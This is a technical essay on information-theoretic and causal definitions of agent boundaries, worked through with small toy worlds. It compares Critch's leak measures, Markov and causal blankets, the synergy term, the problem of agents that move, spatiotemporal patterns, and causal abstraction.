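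This is another reason to take Garrabrant's concern about mixed features seriously. Forcing a feature such as V XOR E into A or P does not remove the dependence it creates. Critch's leaks still measure that dependence, as 1 bit of infiltration if the feature is an output (A) and 1 bit of exfiltration if it is an input (P).

The path condition doesn't test the direction of influence. Suppose the environment tosses a new coin at every step and writes the result directly into the system's outputs, so that A′ = E, while V stays at 0. The path condition holds because V's history carries no information. But infiltration is 1 bit at every step, because the environment controls what should be the system's own actions. An external magnetic field that steered a bacterium's flagella would be such a breach.

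Sakthivadivel measures how far the path condition fails by the *path information gap*, which is the conditional mutual information in the formula above. In the original four-bit world, the gap is 1 bit for a history of any length because the whole record of V reveals the switch only once. Critch's infiltration counts that bit again at every step. The gap therefore better measures the total information that has crossed, while infiltration better reflects how often the environment intervenes.

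Sakthivadivel distinguishes the gap from a second quantity, which measures how easily an observer could tell a recording of the world from the same recording played backward. A steady state that looks different in reverse has to give off heat to sustain itself. Either quantity can be zero while the other is positive, so an exact blanket can exist around something that consumes no energy. The second quantity could help exclude the frozen systems that leak nothing under Critch's definition, because a frozen system looks the same in both directions. It wouldn't be enough to identify an agent, since a steady whirlpool also looks different in reverse.

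### Causal blankets

All the conditions so far start from a given boundary. Rosas and colleagues start with only a division of the world into two processes, X and Y, and derive the boundary from the statistics of how each affects the other's future.

They ask what someone needs to remember about X's past in order to predict Y. A summary U of X's past is *sufficient* if

I(past of X; Y′ | U, past of Y) = 0

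Here the past includes the present and extends back without limit. The distribution is the joint distribution of the two processes, and a scientist would estimate it by measuring them repeatedly. It need not be a steady state, and neither process needs the Markov property.

X's entire past is always a sufficient summary, but usually a wasteful one. To find the smallest, Rosas and colleagues put two pasts of X, x and x*, in the same group exactly when they give the same predictions:

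P(y′ | x, y) = P(y′ | x*, y) for every past y and every next value y′

The label of the group is the summary. It corresponds to A in Critch's notation, because it contains everything about X that makes a difference to Y. The same procedure with X and Y swapped gives P, which contains everything about Y that makes a difference to X. The *causal blanket* is the pair (A, P).

For example, let Y be a die rolled at every step, and let X be a bit that flips after every 6. Of all the die's past rolls, only the latest affects X's next value, and only through whether it was a 6. Rolls of 1 to 5 give identical predictions and fall into one group, so P has two values, "6" and "not 6". X has no effect on the die, so A has only one value and the system has no outputs.

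*Every division into two processes has a causal blanket, and it is unique apart from the names of the groups.* The group label is sufficient because all the pasts in a group give the same predictions. No sufficient summary can merge two pasts from different groups, because it would then give the wrong probabilities for at least one of them, given some past of Y. Every sufficient summary therefore determines the group label, so the label is the smallest such summary.

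The existence of a causal blanket is no evidence of an agent, because this result applies equally to a bacterium and its surroundings, the left and right halves of a rock, or every second molecule in a cup of tea and the rest. The supposed boundary can also contain all of X's history. This happens when every detail of X's past affects Y, because each past then forms its own group.

Rosas and colleagues' construction recovers a sensible boundary when one exists. If a world follows a discrete-time version of Friston's equations with independent noises, and every influence the equations allow is present, then the sensory and active variables in the equations form the causal blanket. The memory objection doesn't apply to this definition, because it never requires X and Y to be independent at a single moment.

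Like Critch's leaks, a causal blanket depends on φ. In the original four-bit world, let X be V and let Y be the switch E. Two successive values of V reveal the switch, after which Y's past adds nothing to a prediction of V. A constant summary P of Y's past is sufficient, so the causal blanket contains no inputs, even though the switch determines at each step whether V flips. If a coin toss resets the switch at each step, V's past no longer reveals the switch's present position, and P becomes the switch itself.

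### The synergy term and the shared coin

Because every division has a causal blanket, Rosas and colleagues need another way to tell good divisions from bad ones. They use the information that the two next states share beyond what both pasts explain:

synergy = I(X′; Y′ | past of X, past of Y)

If this quantity is zero at every step, the two processes' histories are independent given the blanket's history. If it is large, the processes are linked in a way that no summary of their pasts can capture.

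The synergy is one part of a larger total. *Integrated information*, in the version they use, measures how far the world is from one in which X and Y each evolve on their own. It equals

synergy + I(A; Y′ | past of Y) + I(P; X′ | past of X)

The last two terms are the influences that pass through the blanket. In the die example, the synergy and the influence through A are both 0, and the influence through P is about 0.65 bits, which is the uncertainty about whether the die shows a 6. All of the integrated information therefore passes through the blanket.

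The term is most useful for a kind of dependence that Critch's leaks miss entirely. In the earlier example of shared noise, a single fresh coin toss sets both V′ and E′ at every step, and both leaks are zero because nothing in the present state predicts the toss. The pasts don't predict it either, so A and P in the causal blanket have one value each. But once the coin has landed, V′ determines E′:

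synergy = H(V′ | both pasts) − H(V′ | E′, both pasts) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

The table gives the results of the different conditions, in bits. For the momentary condition it uses the values after the first step.

| World | Infiltration per step | One moment: V and E given A and P | Path gap over T steps | Synergy per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed switch makes V flip | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| agent remembers a bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
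| outside writes to the outputs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| shared fresh coin | 0 | 1 | T | 1 |

Any two columns differ in at least one row. The momentary condition gives the remembered bit and the shared coin the same score, although only the remembered bit came through a sensor. Critch's leaks and the synergy term together give sensible results in all four cases. The remembered bit scores zero on both, and each of the other three worlds scores 1 bit on one of them.

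Like low leakage, low synergy doesn't show that there is an agent inside. Two halves of a world that never interact have zero synergy.

Critch's world states are meant to describe everything, so if the shared coin's outcome depends on how it is already spinning, that spin belongs to some part of the present state. If it belongs to E, then E predicts V′, infiltration rises to 1 bit, and Critch's definition detects the breach. The shared coin remains a problem only if its randomness has no trace in the present state and still affects both sides at once.

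Such randomness is common in less detailed descriptions. Sakthivadivel proves that an unrecorded common cause generally destroys a path blanket, unless the boundary's record accounts for the cause's effect. If a model omits temperature, a heat wave that affects both an animal's metabolism and the plants around it would be such a cause.

Rosas and colleagues point out that the synergy can also come from sampling too slowly. Suppose the outside gets a new random bit at every odd step and keeps it, and the inside copies it at the following even step. At full resolution the synergy is zero, and the bit passes from outside to inside. Someone who records only the even steps sees a new value appear on both sides at once and calculates a synergy of 1 bit, so an ordinary input looks like a link that no boundary could carry.

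## Agents that move

All the conditions so far assume that the world is divided the same way in every history. That works for a system that stays in one place. But an agent that responds to its surroundings can end up in different places in different histories, and then no fixed region contains it in all of them.

Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, presented this as an argument against Markov blankets in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023), and credited it to Sam Eisenstat. Demski later withdrew part of the argument after a reply from fellow researcher John Wentworth.

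### No fixed set of regions

Eisenstat's argument starts from a Bayesian network in which each variable describes a small region of space at one time. If an agent sits still, or moves in a predictable direction at a predictable speed, we can draw a blanket around it, because a blanket can include different regions at different times. If the agent's direction depends on what it meets, no set of variables contains the whole agent and nothing else in every history.

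*Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, an earlier summary of the same view, gives the example of a grasshopper that might hop in either of two directions. A blanket that covers both paths includes empty air, and one that stops before the hop leaves out some of the grasshopper.

We can work this out in a world with two cells, left and right. One cell contains the agent and the other is empty. The agent has a memory bit that never changes, so its cell contains a 0 or a 1. At every step a fair coin toss makes a light point left or right, and at the next step the agent is in the cell the light pointed to. Fair coin tosses also set the memory and the starting cell. At any given step, we can choose among four sets of cells:

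| Cells in the set | Contains the agent | Contains empty air |
|---|---|---|
| neither | never | never |
| left | in half of all histories | in half of all histories |
| right | in half of all histories | in half of all histories |
| both | always | always |

A set that fits the agent would need "always" in the middle column and "never" in the last, and none of the four sets has both.

Critch's leak measures reflect the mismatch because they count the agent's own arrivals and departures as breaches. Let the left cell be the viscera, the light the inputs and the right cell the environment, with outputs that never change. The left cell and the light determine what the left cell will contain next, unless the cell is empty and the light points left. In that case, which occurs a quarter of the time, the agent arrives with a memory bit that can't be predicted from the cell and the light, so infiltration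 is 0.25 bits per step. Exfiltration is also 0.25 bits per step, because the agent sometimes leaves for the right cell.

Waiting to see where the agent goes doesn't help, because any set of variables counts as a blanket once we know every value.

Demski considered solving this by giving the model a single variable for each moment of the agent's existence, wherever the agent is. But whoever builds such a model must already have identified the agent, so they don't need a blanket to find it. A model with one variable per neuron has the same problem.

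An organism can also change which variables it occupies without moving, since a cell replaces its molecules over its lifetime. Nave (2022), in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, argues that living systems continually destroy and regenerate their boundaries, so organisms don't have stable Markov blankets. Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, agrees that the boundaries of biological agents are neither unique nor stationary, but he sees this as support for the view that minds can extend beyond the brain, not as a reason to give up blankets.

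### Variables that follow the agent

Wentworth replied that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow. He calls a set of nodes that cuts the graph in two a *structural* Markov blanket. In his more general sense, a blanket is any random variable that makes one group of variables independent of another, including a complicated function of many nodes.

Demski gives the temperature and lighting at the surface of the skin as examples. No single region of space always contains the skin, so no node in the network corresponds to its temperature. But the skin's temperature, wherever the skin is, has a value in every history.

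In the two-cell world, the memory bit and the agent's position are derived variables of this kind. Together they determine the contents of the two cells, and vice versa. If the memory is the viscera, the light is the inputs and the position is the environment, both leaks fall from 0.25 bits to 0. The memory never changes, so the environment can't improve a prediction of it, and the memory doesn't help predict where the agent or the light will be next.

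Wentworth then objected to his own reply. We would presumably have to know where the agent is to know which function of the variables is the blanket, so anyone who describes an agent's boundary as a blanket must already be conditioning on something. He still thought that agent boundaries are basically Markov blankets, but that the simplest setup is missing something about the agent's location.

Demski did not accept this. A probabilistic model can be just a distribution over events, with random variables defined afterwards. Someone can know that skin temperature, lighting and so on form a Markov blanket without knowing where the skin is.

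The two-cell world supports Demski on this point, since we defined the memory bit without knowing the agent's position in any particular history. However, we did need a rule for recognizing the agent in every configuration, which was to look for the cell that isn't empty. For a bacterium in a fully detailed world state, such a rule is much of what a definition of agents was supposed to provide. Derived variables therefore let us test a proposed boundary around a moving agent, but we still need a way to find one.

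### What remains of the argument

Demski at first marked the whole post as no longer endorsed, but later explained in a note that the argument relied on an unnecessary assumption that blankets relate nicely to a causal model. The post's title now exempts non-causal blankets. Eisenstat's argument therefore still applies to structural blankets.

According to Demski, Eisenstat was somewhat satisfied with Wentworth's reply but thought it raised many more questions. A blanket not built from an underlying causal model may lack properties that structural blankets have automatically. Demski guessed that the lost properties would include causal ones, which Critch needs to call one part of a boundary inputs and another part outputs.

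Garrabrant had run into the same tension in the comments on *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. He wanted to treat viscera, boundaries and environments as features of the world rather than as sets of nodes. But his theory of such features could not yet handle the direction of information flow, so he understood why Critch had used nodes.

The original four-bit world shows how much a derived variable can hide. There a switch makes V flip at every step when it is on, and infiltration is 1 bit. Add a clock that alternates between 0 and 1, and define a new bit U:

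- When the clock shows 0, U = V.
- When the clock shows 1, U = V XOR switch.

U, the switch and the clock together determine V, so replacing V with U loses no information. When the switch is on, V flips at every step, but the definition of U cancels each flip, so U never changes. Infiltration is therefore 0 when U is the viscera and the clock is in the environment.

Only the description has changed; the transition rule and φ are the same as before, and the switch still makes V flip. We can object that U is not inside anything, because half the time nobody can read it without looking at the switch. That objection relies on where U is physically stored or on what would happen if someone changed the switch, and conditional independence doesn't capture either. One commenter suggested accepting only derived variables for which interventions correspond to interventions on the underlying physical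 variables.

### Which part carries the position

Critch's definition already allows derived variables, because V, A, P and E are each a function of the whole world state. V can therefore be the agent's interior wherever the agent is. A commenter pointed this out to Demski, who expected it to be equivalent to Wentworth's reply. However, Critch's four parts together must preserve all the information in the world state. If V describes the interior without its location, another part must include the location.

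We can compare the options in a slightly richer world of six bits, in which the agent again occupies one of two cells:

- The *sensor* shows whether a lamp was over the agent's cell one step earlier.
- The *memory* stores the previous sensor reading.
- The *step* bit copies the previous memory. If it is 1, the agent moves to the other cell.
- The *lamp* is over one of the two cells, and a new fair coin toss places it at every step.
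- The *gust* is also a new fair coin toss at every step. If it is 1, it carries the agent to the other cell.
- The *position* changes if exactly one of step and gust is 1. If both are 1, they cancel out.

All six bits start as independent fair coin tosses and remain independent at every later step. The memory belongs to V, the step to A, the sensor to P, and the lamp and gust to E. The table gives the leaks in bits per step for each way of assigning the position. In the calm world, the gust is always 0.

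| Part with the position | Infiltration, calm | Exfiltration, calm | Infiltration, gusts | Exfiltration, gusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V (viscera) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A (outputs) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| P (inputs) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E (environment) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent's position can't belong to the viscera, even in the calm world, because what the agent sees next depends on where it is. If it did, the viscera would affect the inputs without going through the outputs.

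The other three options differ in how they treat the gusts. A gust that carries the agent away is a 1-bit breach if the position is an output, but no breach if the position is an input or part of the environment. Under those last two options, carrying a sleeping person out of a house does not cross the person's boundary.

Choosing the option with the smallest leaks would therefore favor descriptions that overlook such displacement. Critch's own criterion is whether the viscera or the environment mainly controls a feature. In the calm world, the agent's steps control its position, which suggests that position is an output. In the gusty world, steps and gusts influence position equally, so the criterion gives no clear answer.

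An agent that can die causes a different problem. Without the light, the original two-cell world has four possible states, because the agent has two possible positions and two possible memories. If the agent can also die and leave both cells empty, there are five. Critch requires a one-to-one factorization of the world state into V, A, P and E, so their numbers of possible values must multiply to five. Since five is prime, one part must contain the whole world state, and the other three can never vary.

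Adding a third memory value, "no agent", doesn't fix this. Three memory values and two positions make six combinations, which is one too many because an agent that doesn't exist has no position. The number of states in a larger world could factor more conveniently, but V would still need a value in every state, including those without an agent.

### Entities as patterns in one history

*Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017) treats entities as *spatiotemporal patterns* rather than sets of variables. A pattern specifies the values of some variables at some times, for example, that the left cell contains 1 at step 0 and the right cell contains 1 at step 1. It occurs in some histories but not others. An *entity set* is the set of patterns chosen to count as entities.

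Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, gives the reasons for this choice. Gliders in the Game of Life consist of many cells, exchange those cells as they move, and take different paths in different histories. Living organisms plausibly do the same. A set of variables can have many members and include different ones at different times, but it cannot change from one history to another. Biehl concludes that defining entities as sets of variables would exclude some agents. He applies this criticism to Krakauer and colleagues, who define individuals as sets of variables.

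Patterns that extend through time also avoid the problem of matching structures between time steps, because each pattern already includes all its steps. If we instead identify structures separately at each step, we have to decide which structure at the next step is the same one, and this usually fails when similar gliders collide.

Most patterns, such as half a glider together with a distant block, are not plausible entities. Biehl's criterion is that every part of an entity should make every other part more probable. Half a soap bubble hardly ever exists without the other half. A monkey's leg makes the rest of a monkey much more probable, but it does little to raise the probability of a nearby piece of tree trunk.

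*Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks* (2017), by Biehl, Takashi Ikegami and Polani, presents a measure of this. For a given way of splitting a pattern into parts, its *specific local integration* is

log₂ [P(pattern) / product of P(part) over all the parts]

If two cells always agree and each is equally likely to contain 0 or 1, the pattern "both cells contain 1" has probability ½. Each cell also contains 1 with probability ½, so the specific local integration is log₂ [½ / (½ × ½)] = 1 bit.

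This measure scores particular values, and averaging the scores over all values of two variables gives their mutual information. A score can be negative. If the two cells agree only 90% of the time, "both contain 1" scores about 0.85 bits, while "the first contains 1 and the second 0" scores about −2.32 bits. The average score, weighted by probability, is 0.53 bits, which is the cells' mutual information.

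To count as an entity, a pattern must score above zero for every way of splitting it into two or more parts. The lowest of these scores is its *complete local integration*. Suppose we add a third cell, set by an independent coin toss, to the two cells that always agree. Splitting the pattern "all three contain 1" into single cells gives 1 bit. But splitting it into the pair and the third cell gives log₂ [¼ / (½ × ½)] = 0, so the pattern isn't an entity.

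The number of splits grows quickly. A pattern of ten variables, such as five cells over two steps, already has 115,974. Biehl acknowledges that the calculation is infeasible for large systems without significant approximations.

### The distribution behind a single history

Although a pattern belongs to one history, its score depends on the probabilities of many. If the two cells that always agree both contain 1 with probability q, the pattern "both contain 1" scores log₂ (1/q):

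| q | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.64 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 0 |

The cells agree perfectly in every row. Unlike infiltration, this score is not an average over histories, so a rare pattern can score very high. But a pattern that is certain to occur scores 0 however we split it, so if φ puts all its probability on one history, every pattern in that history scores 0. Every boundary then passes Critch's leak test, but no pattern counts as an entity under local integration.

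If a distribution has enough variety, patterns can follow an agent as it moves. In the two-cell world, the pattern "the left cell contains 1 at step 0 and the right cell contains 1 at step 1" has probability 1/8, and each of its two parts has probability 1/4, so its score is log₂ [(1/8) / (1/16)] = 1 bit. The pattern in which the agent stays on the left also scores 1 bit, so different histories can have entities in different places. By contrast, "the left cell contains 1 at step 0 and is empty at step 1" scores 0, because the memory bit doesn't affect whether the agent leaves.

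The measure doesn't reliably leave out the air, though. If the first pattern also specifies that the left cell is empty at step 1, the lowest score over all splits is still 1 bit, because an agent on the right guarantees an empty cell on the left. The lowest score is also 1 bit if the pattern instead specifies that the light pointed right at step 0. The criterion finds things that tend to occur together, which include an agent and some of its surroundings, so an entity can contain the empty cell or the signal the agent responded to.

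### Movement as an action

Biehl and Polani define actions and perceptions for any entity set, so their definitions don't depend on local integration. An entity acts at time t if another possible history contains an entity that

- occupies the same variables at time t,
- has exactly the same surroundings at time t, and
- differs from it at time t + 1.

The surroundings are identical in both histories, so no observer in them could have predicted the difference. Biehl and Polani concede that random events can meet this condition even though intuitively they aren't actions. They rely on the choice of entity set, or on a future definition of goals, to exclude these events.

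The two entities can differ at the next step by having different values in the same variables, which is a *value action*, or by occupying different variables, which is an *extent action*. Suppose the entities in the two-cell world are the patterns that follow the agent's own cell. If the light points right, the agent moves right regardless of its memory. Its memory could have been different, so it performs a value action but no extent action. If the memory rather than the light determined the direction, agents with different memories would move to different cells in the same surroundings, which would be an extent action.

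Many models represent an agent by one variable per time step. Biehl and Polani show that such models allow only value actions, because the agent occupies the same variables in every history. In these models, an action is possible exactly when the surroundings leave some uncertainty about the agent's next state. Wentworth's derived variables similarly turn a change of place into a change in the value of a position variable. Biehl and Polani leave open whether agents that can also act in extent are more capable, and they do not yet have an information-theoretic expression for extent actions.

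They define perception by grouping surroundings that have the same effect on what the entity becomes next. The definition gives a unique answer only if two entities with the same past can't both occur in one history and then differ. The entities that local integration picks out in the two-cell world violate this condition. The pattern that follows the agent from left to right and the pattern that also includes the empty left cell at step 1 have the same past and occur in the same history.

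## What the definitions assume about causes

Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* describes a boundary as something that "approximately causally separates" the viscera from the rest of the world, and its diagram with four missing arrows is a causal diagram in Pearl's style. But the paper measures infiltration and exfiltration statistically, as conditional mutual information under "any given distribution" over world histories. A distribution alone doesn't determine the effects of interventions, so inferring from zero infiltration that a causal arrow is missing requires further assumptions.

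### When zero infiltration means no direct effect

The environment has a *direct effect* on the system if setting E to another value, while V, A and P keep theirs, would change the probabilities of V′ and A′. Zero infiltration at a step rules out a direct effect under three conditions:

- *Complete state.* V, A, P and E together contain everything at the present step that influences the next one.
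- *No same-step effects.* Nothing influences anything else within a single step.
- *Full support.* At that step, φ gives positive probability to every combination of values of V, A, P and E.

The proof uses the fact that a complete state without same-step effects contains every cause of V′ and A′ apart from chance. The transition rule therefore gives the same probabilities, P(v′, a′ | v, a, p, e), whether the values of the four parts arose naturally or someone set them. As shown earlier, zero infiltration means that these probabilities are the same for every e that can occur with the given v, a and p. With full support, every e can occur, so setting E alone never changes the probabilities.

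If the transition rule doesn't depend on E, infiltration is zero under every φ. So when the other two conditions hold, positive infiltration implies a direct effect even without full support. Without full support, however, infiltration can be zero even when there is a direct effect.

Dalcy's remark that Critch's definition is already trivially causal is therefore only partly right. Critch assumes a complete state, and his diagram has arrows only from one step to the next. But he allows any φ, including those without full support. Natural disturbances can replace interventions only if they sometimes change one part of the world without changing the others. If two parts always change together, no one can tell from the histories what would happen if only one changed.

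Full support is also a strong assumption about a physical world. If every history in φ has the same total energy, then the energies of V, A and P determine the energy of E, and many combinations of their states never occur.

### Inputs that copy the environment

The clearest failure of full support is a perfect sensor. In the four-bit world, let P start as an exact copy of E, and let neither of them change. A is still 0, and independent fair coin tosses set V and E. Now compare two mechanisms:

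- *V reads E:* V′ = V XOR E
- *V reads P:* V′ = V XOR P

P equals E in every history, so both mechanisms produce the same histories with the same probabilities. Infiltration and exfiltration are 0 in both cases. But the environment acts on the viscera through the inputs in one world and bypasses them in the other.

Interventions distinguish the two. Suppose V is 0 and P and E are both 1:

| Intervention | V′ if V reads E | V′ if V reads P |
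|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| set P to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| set E to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mechanisms give different results only when P and E differ, which never happens under φ.

An imperfect sensor removes the exact tie, but the problem shrinks slowly as the sensor's error rate rises. If P differs from E with probability d and V reads E, infiltration is the uncertainty about E that remains once P is known. That is 1 bit when d is 0.5, 0.469 bits when d is 0.1, 0.081 bits when d is 0.01, and 0.011 bits when d is 0.001. If V reads P, infiltration is 0 for every d. So the more accurate the sensor, the lower the measured infiltration for the same breach. For example, heat might pass straight through a bacterium's membrane and speed up its internal chemistry. If its surface receptors also register the temperature precisely, infiltration will be low.

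Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, compared two measures in a simulated world and found a similar gap. *Transfer entropy* is the information a source adds about a destination's next state for someone who already knows the destination's past. *Information flow*, proposed by Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani, uses interventions. In Critch's notation, we set V, A and P, draw E from its resulting distribution, and calculate the mutual information between E and V′. Setting P doesn't affect E, so the flow is 1 bit if V reads E and 0 if V reads P.

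The simulated world was a row of cells following rule 54, under which a cell flips whenever at least one of its two neighbors is 1. The row settles into a repeating background with gliders moving across it. The average transfer entropy from a cell to its right-hand neighbor was 0.080 bits, or 0.193 bits when the cell on that neighbor's other side is also known. The information flow was 0.523 bits.

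This difference arises in much of the background, where each cell repeats a short sequence. A cell's own past therefore predicts its next value, so transfer entropy is almost zero. But setting a neighbor to a different value would change the cell's next value, so information flow is strong.

Lizier and Prokopenko also describe when researchers can calculate the effects of interventions without performing any. One standard method adjusts for other variables that could explain the dependence. If the underlying rules are unknown, the method works only when every relevant combination of values has positive probability, which is the same type of requirement as full support.

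Intervention-based measures also have drawbacks as definitions of a boundary. In rule 54, transfer entropy is higher at the gliders than in the background, but information flow is about equally strong in both because the same rule operates everywhere. A purely causal measure would therefore not pick out the patterns that look most like systems. Information flow also depends on φ. If the switch in the four-bit world is always on, there is only one value of E to draw and the flow is 0, even though turning the switch off would stop V from flipping. Channel capacity avoids this problem because it is the maximum over all distributions of E.

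*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) also questions how far such measures describe flows in the undisturbed system, since an intervention disturbs it. In the world with the perfect sensor, P and E differ only if someone forces them to. We can therefore predict the undisturbed world without knowing which of them V reads, but we need to know this if we want to protect the system by covering its sensor.

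### Hidden common causes

If the state is incomplete, infiltration can also indicate an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose a hidden bit C sets E at the start, so that the two always match, and neither ever changes. A scientist records V, A, P and E but not C. A and P are 0, and V starts as an independent fair coin toss. The next value of V could follow any of four rules:

| Rule for V′ | Infiltration without C in the record | Would setting E alone change V′? |
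|---|---|---|
| V XOR E | 1 | yes |
| V XOR C | 1 | no |
| V XOR E XOR C | 0 | yes |
| V | 0 | no |

The verdict can be right or wrong whether or not E influences V′. When V′ = V XOR C, the hidden bit C affects both E and V′, so E predicts V′ without influencing it. When V′ = V XOR E XOR C, the influences of E and C cancel exactly, which hides E's real effect on V′. Every combination of V and E occurs, so gaps in their support do not explain the wrong verdicts.

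Some bacteria have an internal clock synchronized with day and night. Someone who recorded daylight but not the clock could find that daylight predicts the cell's next state, even during a period when only the clock was causing the cell's state to change.

Adding C to the record doesn't necessarily help. If C is inside the system and we count it as part of the viscera, the state is complete, but the viscera then always reveal E. The distribution therefore lacks full support, and infiltration is 0 under all four rules.

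*Directed Information* (2026) measures how far observation misleads by the average KL divergence between the distribution we expect after seeing a variable's value and the one we would get by setting it. In the original four-bit world, seeing that the switch is on and turning it on lead to the same prediction about V′, so the divergence is 0. Under V XOR C it is 1 bit, equal to the infiltration. *Directed information and Pearl's causal calculus* (2011) concludes that we can estimate causal effects reliably without experiments when this divergence is small. However, calculating the divergence requires a causal model, because φ over the recorded variables is the same under V XOR E and V XOR C.

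Critch rules out hidden causes by assumption, since his world state includes everything. Rosas and colleagues, who derive causal blankets from measured data, can't make that assumption. They warn that their summaries support counterfactual claims only if the scientist observes the whole system. Otherwise the summaries are causal only in Clive Granger's sense, in which one process "causes" another if its past improves predictions of the other. The same caution applies to calculating infiltration from measurements rather than from a complete world state.

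### Effects within a time step

In the earlier example of shared noise, a fresh coin toss sets both V′ and E′, and both leaks are 0. We would get the same φ if the environment tossed the coin and the viscera copied the result before the step ended, or if the viscera tossed it and the environment copied the result. Setting E′ by hand would change V′ only if the viscera copy the environment, and in that case the environment controls the viscera completely.

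The synergy of 1 bit shows that something links the two sides, but not which mechanism does. Critch's diagram excludes effects within a single time step, so whether it fits depends on how long a step is. He suggests that a parameter for time-step resolution could be added later and doesn't consider it crucial.

A coarser time resolution can also make a working input look like a breach. Suppose E is a new fair coin toss at every step, P′ = E and V′ = P. Infiltration is 0, because P determines V′. If we record only every other step, V at the next recorded step equals the present E, which is independent of the present P. Infiltration is now 1 bit. Setting E would change that later V, so the causal reading is correct. But the influence passed through the sensor during the skipped step, so whether an effect counts as direct depends on the step length.

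### Does infiltration measure a flow?

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, argue that transfer entropy doesn't measure a flow of information, and they extend the objection to every measure based on conditional mutual information between observed variables. Infiltration is one such measure. On their definition, information flows from X to Y only if we can attribute it solely to X's past.

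One of their examples is nearly the four-bit world. X is a new fair coin toss at every step, and Y′ = Y XOR X. The transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit, but X's past alone provides 0 bits about Y′, and so does Y's past alone. Each variable provides the bit only to someone who already knows the other. Since only the pair carries the information, we have no reason to credit either one.

Transfer entropy can also be too low. Let X and Y be independent fair coin tosses at every step, and let Z′ = X XOR Y. The transfer entropy to Z is 0 from X and 0 from Y, although together X and Y determine Z′. If we also condition on Y's past, the transfer entropy from X rises to 1 bit. Intervening doesn't solve this by itself, because an experimenter who sets X without knowing Y also sees no change in the probabilities of Z′.

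James and colleagues trace the problem to a misreading of conditioning. I(X; Y | Z) is not what remains of the shared information after we subtract Z's contribution, since conditioning can also add information. To separate these effects, they use a *partial information decomposition*, which divides what two inputs X₁ and X₂ tell about an output Y into four parts:

I((X₁, X₂); Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

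R is redundant information, which either input provides alone. U₁ and U₂ are unique information, which only X₁ and only X₂ provide, respectively. S is synergistic information, which the two inputs provide only together. The conditional mutual information I(X₁; Y | X₂) equals U₁ + S, so conditioning on X₂ removes the redundancy and adds the synergy.

For infiltration, one input is E and the other is everything in the system's present state. The table shows three cases for a single step, with V and E as independent fair coin tosses:

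| Mechanism and input | Type of information E has about V′ | Infiltration |
|---|---|---|
| V′ = E, P constant | unique | 1 |
| V′ = V XOR E, P constant | synergistic | 1 |
| V′ = E, P equal to E | redundant | 0 |

The critique matters if the purpose of a boundary is secrecy. When V copies E, anyone who later opens the system can read E. When V′ = V XOR E, the old V acts like a random encryption key, and V′ alone reveals nothing about E. Infiltration is 1 bit in both cases, so we shouldn't interpret it as the amount of information the inside holds about E.

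The distinction matters much less for control, because changing E changes V′ in both cases. It also doesn't affect the test for a direct effect, which depends only on whether infiltration is zero.

James and colleagues suggest that unique information may be a viable measure of flow, but note that no way of quantifying it had gained broad acceptance. *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017) uses a related measure, intrinsic transfer entropy, which leaves out synergy. A measure of this kind would be 0 for the first step of the four-bit world, so it would miss a switch that determines whether V flips. This is a good reason to keep synergy in a definition of boundaries.

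### Intervening on derived variables

So far we have assumed that someone can set E without disturbing V, A or P. This may not be possible when the parts are derived variables. In the earlier example, the bit U equals V when the clock shows 0 and V XOR switch when the clock shows 1. U never changes, so infiltration is 0 when U is the viscera.

Since U′ = U for every combination of U, switch and clock, lack of support doesn't explain this result. By the argument above, the switch has no direct effect on U. But when the clock shows 1, turning the switch on while holding U fixed means also flipping V. If V is then left unchanged, U changes at once.

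*Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a high-level causal model correctly summarizes a more detailed one. A function translates detailed states into high-level states, and interventions have a translation too. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) describes the central requirement, which is that two routes lead to the same high-level state:

- Intervene in the detailed model, work out the resulting state, and translate it.
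- Translate the starting conditions and the intervention, and work out the result in the high-level model.

U fails this test. Suppose V is 0, the switch is off and the clock shows 1, so U is 0. Turning the switch on makes U equal to 0 XOR 1 = 1 in the detailed model, but U stays 0 in a high-level model where it doesn't depend on the switch.

How much a test of this kind excludes depends on which interventions it covers. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) gives increasingly strict definitions. The loosest, *exact transformation*, uses a separate mapping between interventions, which can conceal important differences between the two models. The strictest, *constructive abstraction*, sorts the detailed variables into separate groups and calculates each high-level variable from its own group. This excludes U, which depends on the switch and the clock as well as V.

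Constructive abstraction also excludes agents that move. In the world with two cells and one agent, the agent's memory and position each depend on both cells, so the cells can't be split into one group for memory and another for position.

A looser definition could admit the agent, but only some interventions on it have a clear meaning. To put an agent with memory 1 in the left cell, we set the left cell to 1 and empty the right one. To change the agent's memory to 1 wherever it is, we have to find the agent first, so no fixed setting of the cells can make this change. If we empty the left cell while the agent is there, its memory and position no longer have values.

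Loosening the definition too far makes it useless. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) points out that if the only permitted intervention is to do nothing, a high-level model can count as an exact transformation of a detailed model even though it omits a causal relationship present in the detailed model. The comparison then involves only distributions, so U passes.

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) criticizes researchers for choosing among these definitions by intuition about which models look like abstractions, and proposes instead that a translation should preserve the validity of interventions. To apply this to boundaries, someone must still specify the relevant interventions, much as someone must specify φ for Critch's measures.

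### Inferring order from independence

Garrabrant's theory of finite factored sets doesn't assume a given list of variables. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) argues that Pearl's methods infer causes from statistics together with a prior division of the world into variables. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom may start with the wrong division. Even the four-bit world, which has only 16 states, can be factored in 181,880,899,201 ways by Garrabrant's count.

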